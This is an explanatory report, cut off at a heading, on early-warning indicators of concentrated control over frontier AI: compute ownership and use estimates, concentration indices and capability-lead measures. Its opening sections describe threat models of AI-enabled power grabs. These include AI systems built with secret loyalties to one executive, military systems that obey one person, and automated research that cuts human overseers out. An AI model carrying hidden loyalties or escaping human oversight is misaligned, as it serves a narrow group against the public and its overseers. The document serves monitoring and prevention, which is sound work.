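# Early-Warning Indicators for Concentration of Control over Frontier AI and Compute

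## What concentration of control means and when it becomes entrenched

Control over artificial intelligence (AI) becomes concentrated when one organisation, or a few people inside it, gains a growing share of the power to build, run, withhold or direct the most capable AI systems. Researchers worry about entrenchment, the point after which nobody else can meaningfully contest or reverse that control. An early-warning indicator is a quantity that tends to change, or an event that tends to occur, early enough before entrenchment for someone to act.

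Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system can leave the frontier without changing. Training and running these systems takes compute, which means specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and the computing power they supply. Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the electric power capacity the company disclosed, and that Anthropic probably had over 1 million at the end of 2025.

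Developers also use their systems inside their own organisations, often before release and sometimes without ever releasing them. This internal deployment means that outsiders judge a developer by models it may already have surpassed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) noted that developers were already deploying models internally months before release, and that no rule then required them to disclose publicly what those models could do.

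### Acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others", a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. By this definition, a company with a vast stock of chips and no way to override anyone has resources but not yet much power.

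Their definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration requires three conditions. First, AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire economic, political, military or epistemic power (power over what people know and believe). Second, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched in a self-reinforcing order that others cannot meaningfully contest or reverse.

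An actor can acquire control through unequal access to AI systems, and Stead and Hobbs distinguish three speeds at which this can happen. A lead may build up gradually and reinforce itself. It may open rapidly if one laboratory's systems begin to improve themselves. Or control may change hands instantly, when someone hacks the systems, builds particular loyalties into them or seizes them by force or policy. Unequal access to hardware is another route, and hardware is already concentrated. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute capacity. But these figures describe different layers of the industry, and no company dominates all of them. A firm does not decide what runs on the chips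 it has sold. A developer might even share its systems widely and still capture almost all of the economic benefit.

Entrenchment is the part that an early-warning scheme tries to get ahead of. Stead and Hobbs list five mechanisms that could produce it:

1. Unitary leadership. Heads of state have needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, and company leaders have needed boards and executives. Loyal AI systems could carry out a leader's will without them.
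2. Human redundancy. People hold a stake in institutions because those institutions need their labour, their custom, their military service and their cooperation. Automation could remove each of these needs.
3. Entrenched superiority. Pressure from rival countries or companies has often brought leaders down, and a capability lead that feeds on itself could end that pressure.
4. Values lock-in. Leaders die and societies change their minds, but values embedded in AI systems might persist through both.
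5. Technological dependency. A society may come to need particular AI systems in order to function, or the alternatives may disappear.

For each mechanism, somebody can still object today, such as a board, a workforce, a rival, a successor, or a customer who can go elsewhere. It seems more useful to think of entrenchment as the loss of the last effective objector than as a percentage of the market. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supports this reading, arguing that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available correction mechanisms would fail. Monitoring that counts only chips and models would therefore miss whether anyone can still object effectively.

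### Between AI projects and within one

According to Forethought, control can become more concentrated if there are fewer frontier projects, or if fewer people matter within a project.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give three reasons to expect fewer frontier AI projects. The first is cost. They cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and note that frontier AI has many features of a natural monopoly, with huge upfront costs and low costs of serving each additional customer. The second is accelerating progress, because the first project to automate AI research might quickly outpace its competitors. The third is that governments might merge the work into a single project to keep it secure or to pool compute. A US congressional commission had already called for a Manhattan Project for AI. The leading project could then prolong a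 temporary lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

Within a project, control depends on who can use the best systems. Many employees now have access to them, including versions with few safeguards, because they need them for their work. As capabilities grow more dangerous, a company has good security reasons to restrict that access, but a chief executive may be able to demand an exemption. The executive could also, in principle, instil secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions that make a system serve one person. Automated AI research would concentrate control further, because if AI systems design, code and test their successors, the human researchers who used to see what was going on may no longer be involved.

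The number of competing companies is not enough to show whether control is concentrated, because power can also be concentrated within them. Hadshar agreed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that closely matched companies could still leave intolerable power with a small group of executives. Evidence from inside companies is hard to interpret because locking down a dangerous model looks much the same whether the motive is caution or control.

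### Market power, slow routes and coups

Most public worry about AI and concentration is about markets. In a November 2026 speech reported in the Tribune's *AI's biggest risk lies in concentration of capital and power*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that a few dominant AI companies could capture a disproportionate share of the gains. Von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, fears that firms controlling personal AI agents, which shop, book and write emails for their users, could charge unreasonable commissions and impose unfair terms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a broad category that also covers inequality: concentration of power and resources that leads to inequitable distribution of benefits.

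These harms are serious, but they leave a stronger body outside the firm that can fine it or break it up. Entrenchment would weaken that body by changing what political power rests on. Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have had to bargain with large numbers of people because states have needed soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers. (Ball leads a team at OpenAI on the subject and writes in a personal capacity.) If machines can supply force, administration and revenue, that bargain may end.

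80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes an economic and an epistemic route to concentrated power, in addition to outright power grabs. On the economic route, AI companies come to provide most of a government's revenue, and the government loses its self-interested reason to look after its citizens. In the interview, Hadshar compares this to oil states. She says oil supplies roughly 30% of Norway's revenue and nearer 70% in the Gulf states, where political representation is minimal, but allows that Norway's older democratic institutions may explain the difference in representation instead. In a more extreme version, a company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI grows faster than everyone else for long enough to own almost everything. No company today earns as much as 1% of world output, and 80,000 Hours concedes that all of these routes are quite speculative.

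The epistemic route works by weakening people's ability to understand events and coordinate a response. Secrecy, speed, AI advisers that favour their makers, and deliberate persuasion campaigns could each do this. This is the least studied of the dynamics, but it deserves particular attention here because it would cloud the judgement of the journalists, courts and officials who would have to interpret the warning signs.

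A coup is a sudden and illegal seizure of state power. Forethought describes several ways AI could enable one, such as military systems that obey one person or are hacked by an attacker, and points out that historical coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. Gradual concentration can happen through steps that are each lawful, such as a chip order, a tighter access policy or a government contract. It may also make a coup more likely. Forethought considers the danger of a coup significantly higher where one project is far ahead, and Hadshar expects that power grabs will often come at the end of "some long, messy process", when the best time to intervene has passed.

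### Why timing matters

As control becomes entrenched, the evidence for it improves, but acting on that evidence becomes harder and eventually perhaps impossible. Early on, a lead of a few months or a large purchase of chips can have innocent explanations, and Hadshar doubts that observers would easily distinguish normal amounts of corruption and collusion among business elites from the beginning of a permanent loss of power. Yet at that stage a government can ask for information or keep a second supplier, and it loses little if the alarm proves false. Once one company's systems run the administration, everyone can see the dependence, but a ministry that wants to leave has no other supplier to turn to. Strikes similarly lose their force when machines do the work.

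Existing remedies may be too slow to prevent entrenchment. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* remarked, "Antitrust moves slowly". Hadshar objects to relying on antitrust for a different reason, which is that the risk calls for restrictions on the AI systems themselves, and competition law does not supply these. A market crash could also shorten the time available to act. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. On the other hand, Hadshar thinks that human labour might become more valuable for a while before it loses value, because manual work is hard to automate. This would give people extra leverage just when they need to strengthen their institutions. Acting early is also risky, which is why democracies argue over militant democracy, the doctrine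 that a democracy may restrict its enemies before they are strong enough to abolish it.

The difference between leading and lagging indicators therefore matters. A leading indicator changes before the concentration it is meant to predict. One example is the share of a developer's AI research that AI systems carry out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes tracking this share through measures such as the proportion of code commits or experiments that AI agents complete. The proposal is meant to warn of rapid capability gains. Using the share to warn of concentration would require comparing developers, because if they all automate at the same pace, the share rises everywhere and nobody pulls ahead. Much of the necessary data is proprietary.

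A lagging indicator changes only after concentration has happened. One example is share of revenue from AI services, a standard measure in competition policy. Customers can only buy what a company has released, and by then the company may have used something better internally for months. A developer's share could even fall while its control grows, if it kept its best system for its own use.

### Will power stay dispersed anyway?

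There is a respectable case that none of this will be needed. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. Von Thun describes models as increasingly interchangeable for most tasks, which keeps switching cheap. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI at all, so a challenger would have a large pool to draw on, at least if its owners were willing to sell. (The leader could buy from the same pool.)

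80,000 Hours adds several reasons why the future might resemble the present. AI capabilities may hit a low ceiling in the areas that matter, such as persuasion. Automated research may produce only a weak feedback loop, in which case no developer pulls far ahead. Progress might depend more on compute used while running models than on enormous training runs, and more companies could then afford to compete. Existing powers, including voters and the press, will fight to keep what they have. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. It attributes only about 8% to routes that involve a company leader alone, mainly because the company's own government can see it growing and has the means to stop it. Both figures are largely gut estimates, made on the assumption that superintelligence arrives this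 century and reliably does what its controllers intend.

Opponents of this view mostly accept its description of today's market but disagree about what happens when AI speeds up AI research. Cotra argues that the leader's advantage can then become decisive even if the follower falls no further behind in time. Suppose a follower trails the leader by three months. If the leader gains one point a month on some index of capability, the gap is three points. If automation raises the pace to ten points a month, the same three-month lag becomes a gap of thirty points. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects such automation to bring much faster gains within a year or two.

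Competition may also fade without any such acceleration. Von Thun thinks that agents could tip the market towards monopoly or oligopoly, because an assistant that knows its user's habits and acts through their bank, calendar and email is far harder to leave than a chatbot. Google already bundles its agent with Search and Android, and Microsoft bundles its own with Office. Leaders' good intentions are not a reliable safeguard either. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, relaying a report by The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief executive told staff that domination by one company would be "terrible" and that OpenAI must not lose ground. The account is third-hand, but one would expect both statements from a company in a race.

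The case for dispersal describes the present well but is much weaker as a forecast. It depends heavily on the feedback from automated research staying modest, which developers can measure long before the public can. Hadshar argues that even if the feedback stays modest and progress is slower, control could still become concentrated through the economic and epistemic routes. The estimate by nonplus assumes a government that can see what a company is doing, which is an argument for monitoring.

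### The chain a monitor follows

The accounts above suggest looking for signs of concentration in the following order. An organisation first accumulates resources, mainly compute, and uses them to build more capable AI than its rivals. It then uses its best system internally, especially for AI research, which can widen its lead while outsiders still see the older model. As AI systems take over work from staff, control of those systems may pass to fewer people. Finally, governments and customers become unable to do without the organisation, and their payments fund more compute.

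This order is a working assumption based on Forethought and on Stead and Hobbs, and real cases may not follow it. A state that seizes a company gains command without buying any chips. Bundling can also create dependence early, while the supplier's models are no better than anyone else's. A monitor therefore has to check every link, even when the earlier ones show no warning signs.

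## Measuring how much compute one organisation controls

Compute is the easiest part of the chain to observe from outside, because chips, buildings and power supplies leave traces in company accounts, permits and satellite images. But OpenAI's share of compute at the end of 2025 was about 9%, 10 to 15% or 28%, depending on what one counts and divides by. It was close to zero if one counts only the chips the company owns. Tracking such a share over time requires deciding which compute to count, whom to attribute it to, and what total to compare it with.

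### Which compute to count

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a running set of estimates, converts chips of different speeds into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

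Anyone measuring compute must also decide whether to count chips when they are ordered, sold or operating. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 12 to 16 million were operating. Nvidia records revenue when hardware reaches its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and installation takes further weeks or months. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's count of Nvidia chips, lists deployed, installing and announced chips separately. Early-warning indicators should do the same, because announced chips are the earliest evidence but also the least reliable. For example, customers cancelled or delayed some of their large orders for Nvidia's Blackwell racks when the racks had heating problems.

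When an organisation's chip count isn't public, its power capacity can be used to estimate its compute. OpenAI has disclosed 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its power capacity tripled each year, but Epoch estimates that its compute roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Power capacity alone would therefore understate the growth in compute of a company that buys the newest chips.

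Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 followed with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824 MW. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a wider margin than the gap between first and third place. The leader also depends on the measure, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should overtake them all in 2028 with 2,263 MW.

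A ranking of sites shows where someone could run a very large training job in one place, but it is a poor guide to how much compute an organisation controls in total. Even the training advantage of a single site is uncertain. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues note in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models on chips spread over several campuses.

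### Whose compute it is

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. In its ownership estimates, Epoch counts rented chips under the company that rents them out.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held the most AI compute at the end of 2025, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. Google's own TPU chips accounted for almost 4 million of these. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71% by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024.

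These shares rely heavily on inference, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Nvidia has said several times that its largest four or five customers supply about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, checks the result against each company's capital spending, and then runs simulations that vary the uncertain numbers to produce a range. Most of what Epoch infers about Oracle's purchases in 2024 rests on one research firm's estimate. Epoch also raised Meta's assumed share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from about 11% to about 13% for 2025, because the old figure no longer fitted Meta's spending. A change of one or two points in an ownership share may therefore come from an analyst's judgement rather than a change in purchases.

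The same data contradict the claim by Stead and Hobbs that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute. Epoch's 71% also includes Meta and Oracle. Subtracting Meta's roughly 10 points leaves about 61%, which is already below two-thirds, and subtracting Oracle's share would lower it further.

The claim probably comes from one of two similar statistics. The first is the five companies' share, which Epoch AI rounded to "about two-thirds" in a newsletter item. The second is from CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), which cites Synergy Research Group and gives the three companies 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure. But that spending covers ordinary storage and computing as well as AI, and it excludes the chips Google uses for itself. A monitoring scheme should not use the three-company version as a baseline.

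Estimates of who uses compute differ from estimates of who owns it. The table shows median estimates of use at the end of 2025, with 90% intervals, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026). The last column shows each median as a share of the total for the five developers.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
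| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The estimate for OpenAI is relatively firm because the company has disclosed its power capacity. The estimate for Google DeepMind is much weaker because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and uses such as recommending videos and placing advertisements. If the other four medians are right, DeepMind's interval corresponds to between 18% and 36% of the total, so its share could double within that range without outsiders being sure that it had.

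Someone who neither owns nor rents a chip may also be able to stop its use. Cloud companies borrow against their chips. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) describes how CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion with its H100s as collateral. Outside investors will co-own Meta's Hyperion data centre. Governments can block sales, as the United States has done with sales of its most advanced chips to China. A company can also earn revenue from chips it does not operationally control. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue. Counting that compute as OpenAI's would raise its total by around 25%.

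One workable rule is to credit each chip to whoever decides what runs on it, and to keep a separate list of those who could cut off access to it. This is a suggestion, not an established standard. The separate list matters for tracking entrenchment because an owner who leases out chips can object to what the lessee does by refusing to renew the lease, but loses that power if the lessee buys the chips.

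### What to divide by

OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents are about 9% of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, 10 to 15% of those in operation, and 28% of those used by the five developers in the table. The total in operation is the better denominator for estimating how much compute a challenger might find to rent. The five-developer total is better for judging whether one developer can outspend its rivals on research, because chips used to rank advertisements don't contribute to rival models. Epoch's list of five contains only American companies, so that total could omit a Chinese developer that reached the frontier.

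A government may want to know the share of compute within its own borders, since it can inspect or regulate the data centres there. Pilz and colleagues assembled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from public sources, including only systems that had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when they began operating. In March 2025 the United States hosted around 75% of the total performance in the dataset and China around 15%. A machine's location does not show who owns or uses it, and many of these systems are open to remote customers.

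The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, including 43% of Meta's compute, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues decline to compare companies because one additional system could change the ranking. They are more confident about the shift from public to private ownership. Companies held less than 40% of the performance in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The largest known public machine, El Capitan in California, had 22% of the performance of the largest private one. Governments can rent cloud compute, but they would then depend on the firms they might need to restrain.

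### Concentration in a single number

Competition authorities summarise a whole set of shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). If s₁, s₂ and so on are the holders' percentage shares, then

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index runs from near 0, when very many holders have tiny shares, to 10,000, when one holder has everything. Squaring the shares gives large holders extra weight. The index comes from merger control and is borrowed here to measure control over AI.

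An invented example shows why ownership and use need separate calculations. Suppose that companies A, B, C and D own 30, 25, 20 and 10% of all compute, and fifteen others own 1% each. Company C then leases all its compute exclusively to company D.

| Holder | Share owned | Share used after the lease |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% |
| B | 25% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 0% |
| D | 10% | 30% |
| Fifteen others | 1% each | 1% each |
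| **HHI** | **2,040** | **2,440** |

The index by ownership is 900 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 15 = 2,040, both before and after the lease. The index by use rises to 900 + 625 + 900 + 15 = 2,440, because Company D's share of compute in use has gone from 10% to 30%, level with the largest holder. The increase is twice the product of C's and D's original shares (2 × 20 × 10 = 400), the same as if the two companies had merged.

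For scale, the 2023 Merger Guidelines of the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, though the companies can rebut this presumption. The thresholds in the previous guidelines, from 2010, were 2,500 and 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), which adds that courts may give market structure less weight than the agencies do. The agencies confirmed in February 2025 that the 2023 version would stay in force, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025), and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) still presents it as their guidance.

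The lease in the example would easily exceed both thresholds if it were a merger, but the presumption applies only to mergers. A company that reaches the same share by buying chips, or by renting them from many providers, never triggers it, however high the index rises.

A similar lease took place in 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from its rival xAI (now SpaceXAI). Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Moving those 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the table of use raises the HHI among the five developers from about 2,220 to about 2,360. An increase of 140 points would be enough to count in a merger review. But a higher HHI need not mean that anyone is close to control, since this lease strengthened the third-largest developer, not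 the largest.

The level of the index depends heavily on whose compute is counted in the total. The HHI for five holders is at least 2,000, even if their shares are equal, so any list of five developers exceeds the merger threshold of 1,800. For worldwide ownership, Epoch's figures imply an HHI of at most about 1,600, which is below the threshold, provided that nobody outside the top five owns more than 5%. That limit holds even if Microsoft owns as much as Google. Changes in the index, measured on a fixed list, are more informative than its level.

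Changes in the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) can also mislead, because the index can fall while the largest developer's share grows. Suppose three developers hold 35%, 35% and 30% of the compute, and some years later one holds 40% and twelve others hold 5% each. The HHI has fallen from 3,350 to 1,900, but the leader has grown and no longer has a rival close to its size. A monitor should report the largest share, and its gap to the second largest, alongside the HHI.

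The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is far higher for chip makers. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of sales by value at 83% in early 2026, which alone contributes 6,889 points. This share somewhat overstates Nvidia's position, since Google's own chip designs account for about a fifth of the world's AI compute, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new computing power in China. Further up the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the equipment needed for state-of-the-art chips.

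A chip maker has influence because it decides whom to supply first when chips are scarce. Vipra and Myers West report that in 2023 even Microsoft listed chip availability as a business risk. A chip maker that favoured one developer for a year or two could change every developer's share of compute, so large allocations are worth watching.

### The signs that come earliest

The shares above cover chips that someone has already bought or switched on, but plans for new data centres become visible much sooner. Large AI data centres take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which draws on Epoch's data. Power contracts and building permits usually come before construction. Epoch looks for gas turbine permits and estimates a site's capacity from the cooling equipment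 visible in satellite images. It adds a planned site to its database only once construction has started, so someone who reads permit applications directly could learn of the site some months earlier.

Capital spending gives a broader signal. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, and in the spring of 2026 Quartz (2026) reported projections of $600 to $700 billion for the year. These totals are weak evidence of concentration because all four companies are spending more. A monitor would look for one company whose spending grows much faster than the others'. None of the four reports AI spending separately, and a large part of Amazon's capital spending goes to warehouses.

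Capital spending also identifies only the owners of compute, not the developers that rent it. For those developers, the equivalent indicators are contracts and compute budgets. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the figure for 2025. Financing may also become more informative. Epoch expected the combined capital spending of the five largest owners to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that have to borrow must tell their lenders who will pay for the capacity, and some of that information becomes public.

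Chip orders come later than permits but are more specific about the buyer. By August 2024, Google had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, worth about $15 billion. Anyone who knew of the order could have anticipated part of the growth in Google's compute in 2025.

For all these signs, the important measure is the difference between one organisation's growth and everyone else's. A deliberately simple projection by Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their use every year, while the world total triples. Their joint share would double in two and a half years and reach around 80% within five. Epoch doubts that such growth can continue without dramatic changes in the economy, because spending on AI is already approaching 1% of world output. Even so, a difference in growth rates can reveal a trend towards concentration years before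 the share itself looks alarming.

The construction signs would not have given warning of the Colossus 1 lease, because the site had been running since 2024 and the agreement required no new permit, turbine or chip. A contract can transfer existing capacity almost at once, while building more takes years, so anyone who tracks only construction will miss the fastest changes in who controls compute.

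### What a compute share misses

A small share of compute is weak evidence that a developer is harmless, because developers differ in how much they get out of their compute. A developer that halves the computation needed for a given result has in effect doubled its chips, but a count of chips won't show this. Epoch cautions that the five developers with the most compute are not necessarily the leaders in model quality, and it describes open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and run, as not too far behind.

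Converting chips to H100-equivalents can also overstate or understate their usefulness. Pilz and colleagues cite an industry assessment that AMD's MI300X is less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, despite its higher theoretical performance, because its software is less mature. Conversely, Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power, yet on some tasks it runs finished models about as well, because it moves data in and out of memory quickly. For that kind of work, Pilz and colleagues recommend comparing memory bandwidth instead of operations per second. Choosing the right measure will matter more if developers hand their research to large numbers of AI agents, since running agents means running finished models.

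Some sites also remain undiscovered. Epoch's database covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites, and small data centres are the hardest to locate. Companies sometimes withhold information so that rivals can't judge their position. In China, owners have another reason for secrecy, because earlier announcements of supercomputers led to US sanctions, and smugglers may have brought in more than 100,000 restricted chips in 2024.

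Estimates of total sales limit how much compute anyone can hide. A tenth of all the compute sold by the end of 2025 is about 2 million H100-equivalents, nearly seven times the size of Colossus 1. Sales of that many chips would be hard to leave out of chipmakers' accounts. A lease is easier to hide, because the chips stay where they are and the owner's reported holdings remain correct.

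## Measuring how far one developer is ahead of its rivals

Two developers with the same number of chips can build very different models, so a monitor also has to compare the models. A capability lead is the distance between one developer's best system and its rivals' best, measured in points on an index or in months. Outsiders can measure it fairly well for models they can use, but they have to estimate it for models that a developer keeps to itself.

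### From benchmark scores to one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. No single benchmark can track the best models for long, because they soon get nearly everything right. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, leading benchmarks often saturate in this way within two years of release.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around the problem by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them in mid-2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which is similar to how examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. If enough models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. A model tested only on the new benchmark can then be compared with one tested only on the old.

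Epoch AI estimates three quantities at once: each model's capability C, each benchmark's difficulty D, and each benchmark's slope α, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. They fit together as follows:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them.

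The formula also shows that saturation makes a lead harder to see. If two models are two points apart, one just above ARC-AGI's difficulty and one just below, their expected scores differ by about 10 percentage points. If the models are at 165 and 167, their expected scores differ by about half a percentage point, which random variation easily hides. Anyone watching only that benchmark would conclude that the leaders were now level.

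The index has this problem too, but less severely. Epoch ranks a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. A model far ahead of everything else, which is the kind a monitor would most want to rank, could therefore be hard to rank until someone wrote harder tests.

Test conditions also affect scores. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark, under the standard conditions that apply to every company, and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

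There are two further reasons for caution about the index. According to *General capability*, modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, as with IQ, so a step from 130 to 135 may not equal one from 160 to 165. Google DeepMind, one of the developers ranked, also funded the underlying paper and supplied some of its authors, although Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product.

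### From points to months

The simplest conversion divides the gap by the speed at which the frontier moves:

lead in months = 12 × (leader's score − follower's score) / points gained per year

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 and its nearest rival scored 165. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, and it earlier estimated about 15 points a year since April 2024. At those rates, a two-point lead equals 1.6 to 1.7 months of progress. Even that lead may not have been real, because Epoch's 90% intervals for record-setting models of 2024 and 2025 are roughly three to seven points wide.

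By November the leader had changed. Globaia, a site that redraws Epoch's data, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, seven points above GPT-6 Astra's 167. At 14 points a year, that would be a six-month lead, which is much more serious. But the two scores come from different editions of the index, and old scores can shift by a few points each time Epoch refits it. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second on its own separate index. Six months is probably too high, and a monitor should recalculate the lead once both companies' newest models have scores from the same edition.

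The other way to measure a lead in months is to count the time until a rival catches up. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 when it came out on 17 December 2024. The next reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering) to beat it was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.6 on 31 March 2025, three and a half months later. This count depends only on which score is higher, so the objection about the size of a point doesn't apply. But nobody can know the final count until a rival catches up, and it keeps growing if none does.

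### The gap, time at the top and open models

Analysts compile the following series to track progress and competition. Reading them as warnings of concentrated control is an adaptation.

If control were concentrating, the gap between the best and second-best developer would widen over several releases in a row. A single jump is weak evidence, since each new release produces one. The comparison has to be between each company's best model, because the second-best model overall often belongs to the leader.

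The same caution applies to time at the top, because measuring how long each model led can understate how long its developer led. The Decoder, citing Epoch's researcher Jaeho Lee, reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The leading model then changed 17 times up to mid-2026, and the median stay was about seven weeks. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini and then its o1 held the record from September 2024 to the end of March 2025. OpenAI therefore led for more than six months, although neither model led for as long as four.

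Globaia counts 12 changes in which company held the lead from March 2023 to November 2026, or roughly one every three months since GPT-4 lost it. If control were concentrating, most new records would come from the company that already held the previous one. GPT-4 is a useful comparison for long leads, because OpenAI led with it for a year and rivals still caught up.

Open-weight models are what outsiders could still use if the leading companies cut everyone off. Estimates on Epoch AI's scale have put the best of them three to four months behind the frontier. The gap may be larger, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek make some of the strongest open models, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A growing lag would leave outsiders with a poorer fallback. The lag could also grow abruptly,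 without any technical breakthrough, if a few companies stopped publishing their weights.

So far these figures do not suggest that one developer is pulling ahead of the others with its released models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in the summer of 2026 the top three models on Artificial Analysis' index were within two points of each other: Claude Opus 5 at 61, Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Two of the three were Anthropic's, though, and every model to lead Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. A small group of companies is competing for first place. Only the jump in November needs a closer look.

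### The models outsiders cannot use

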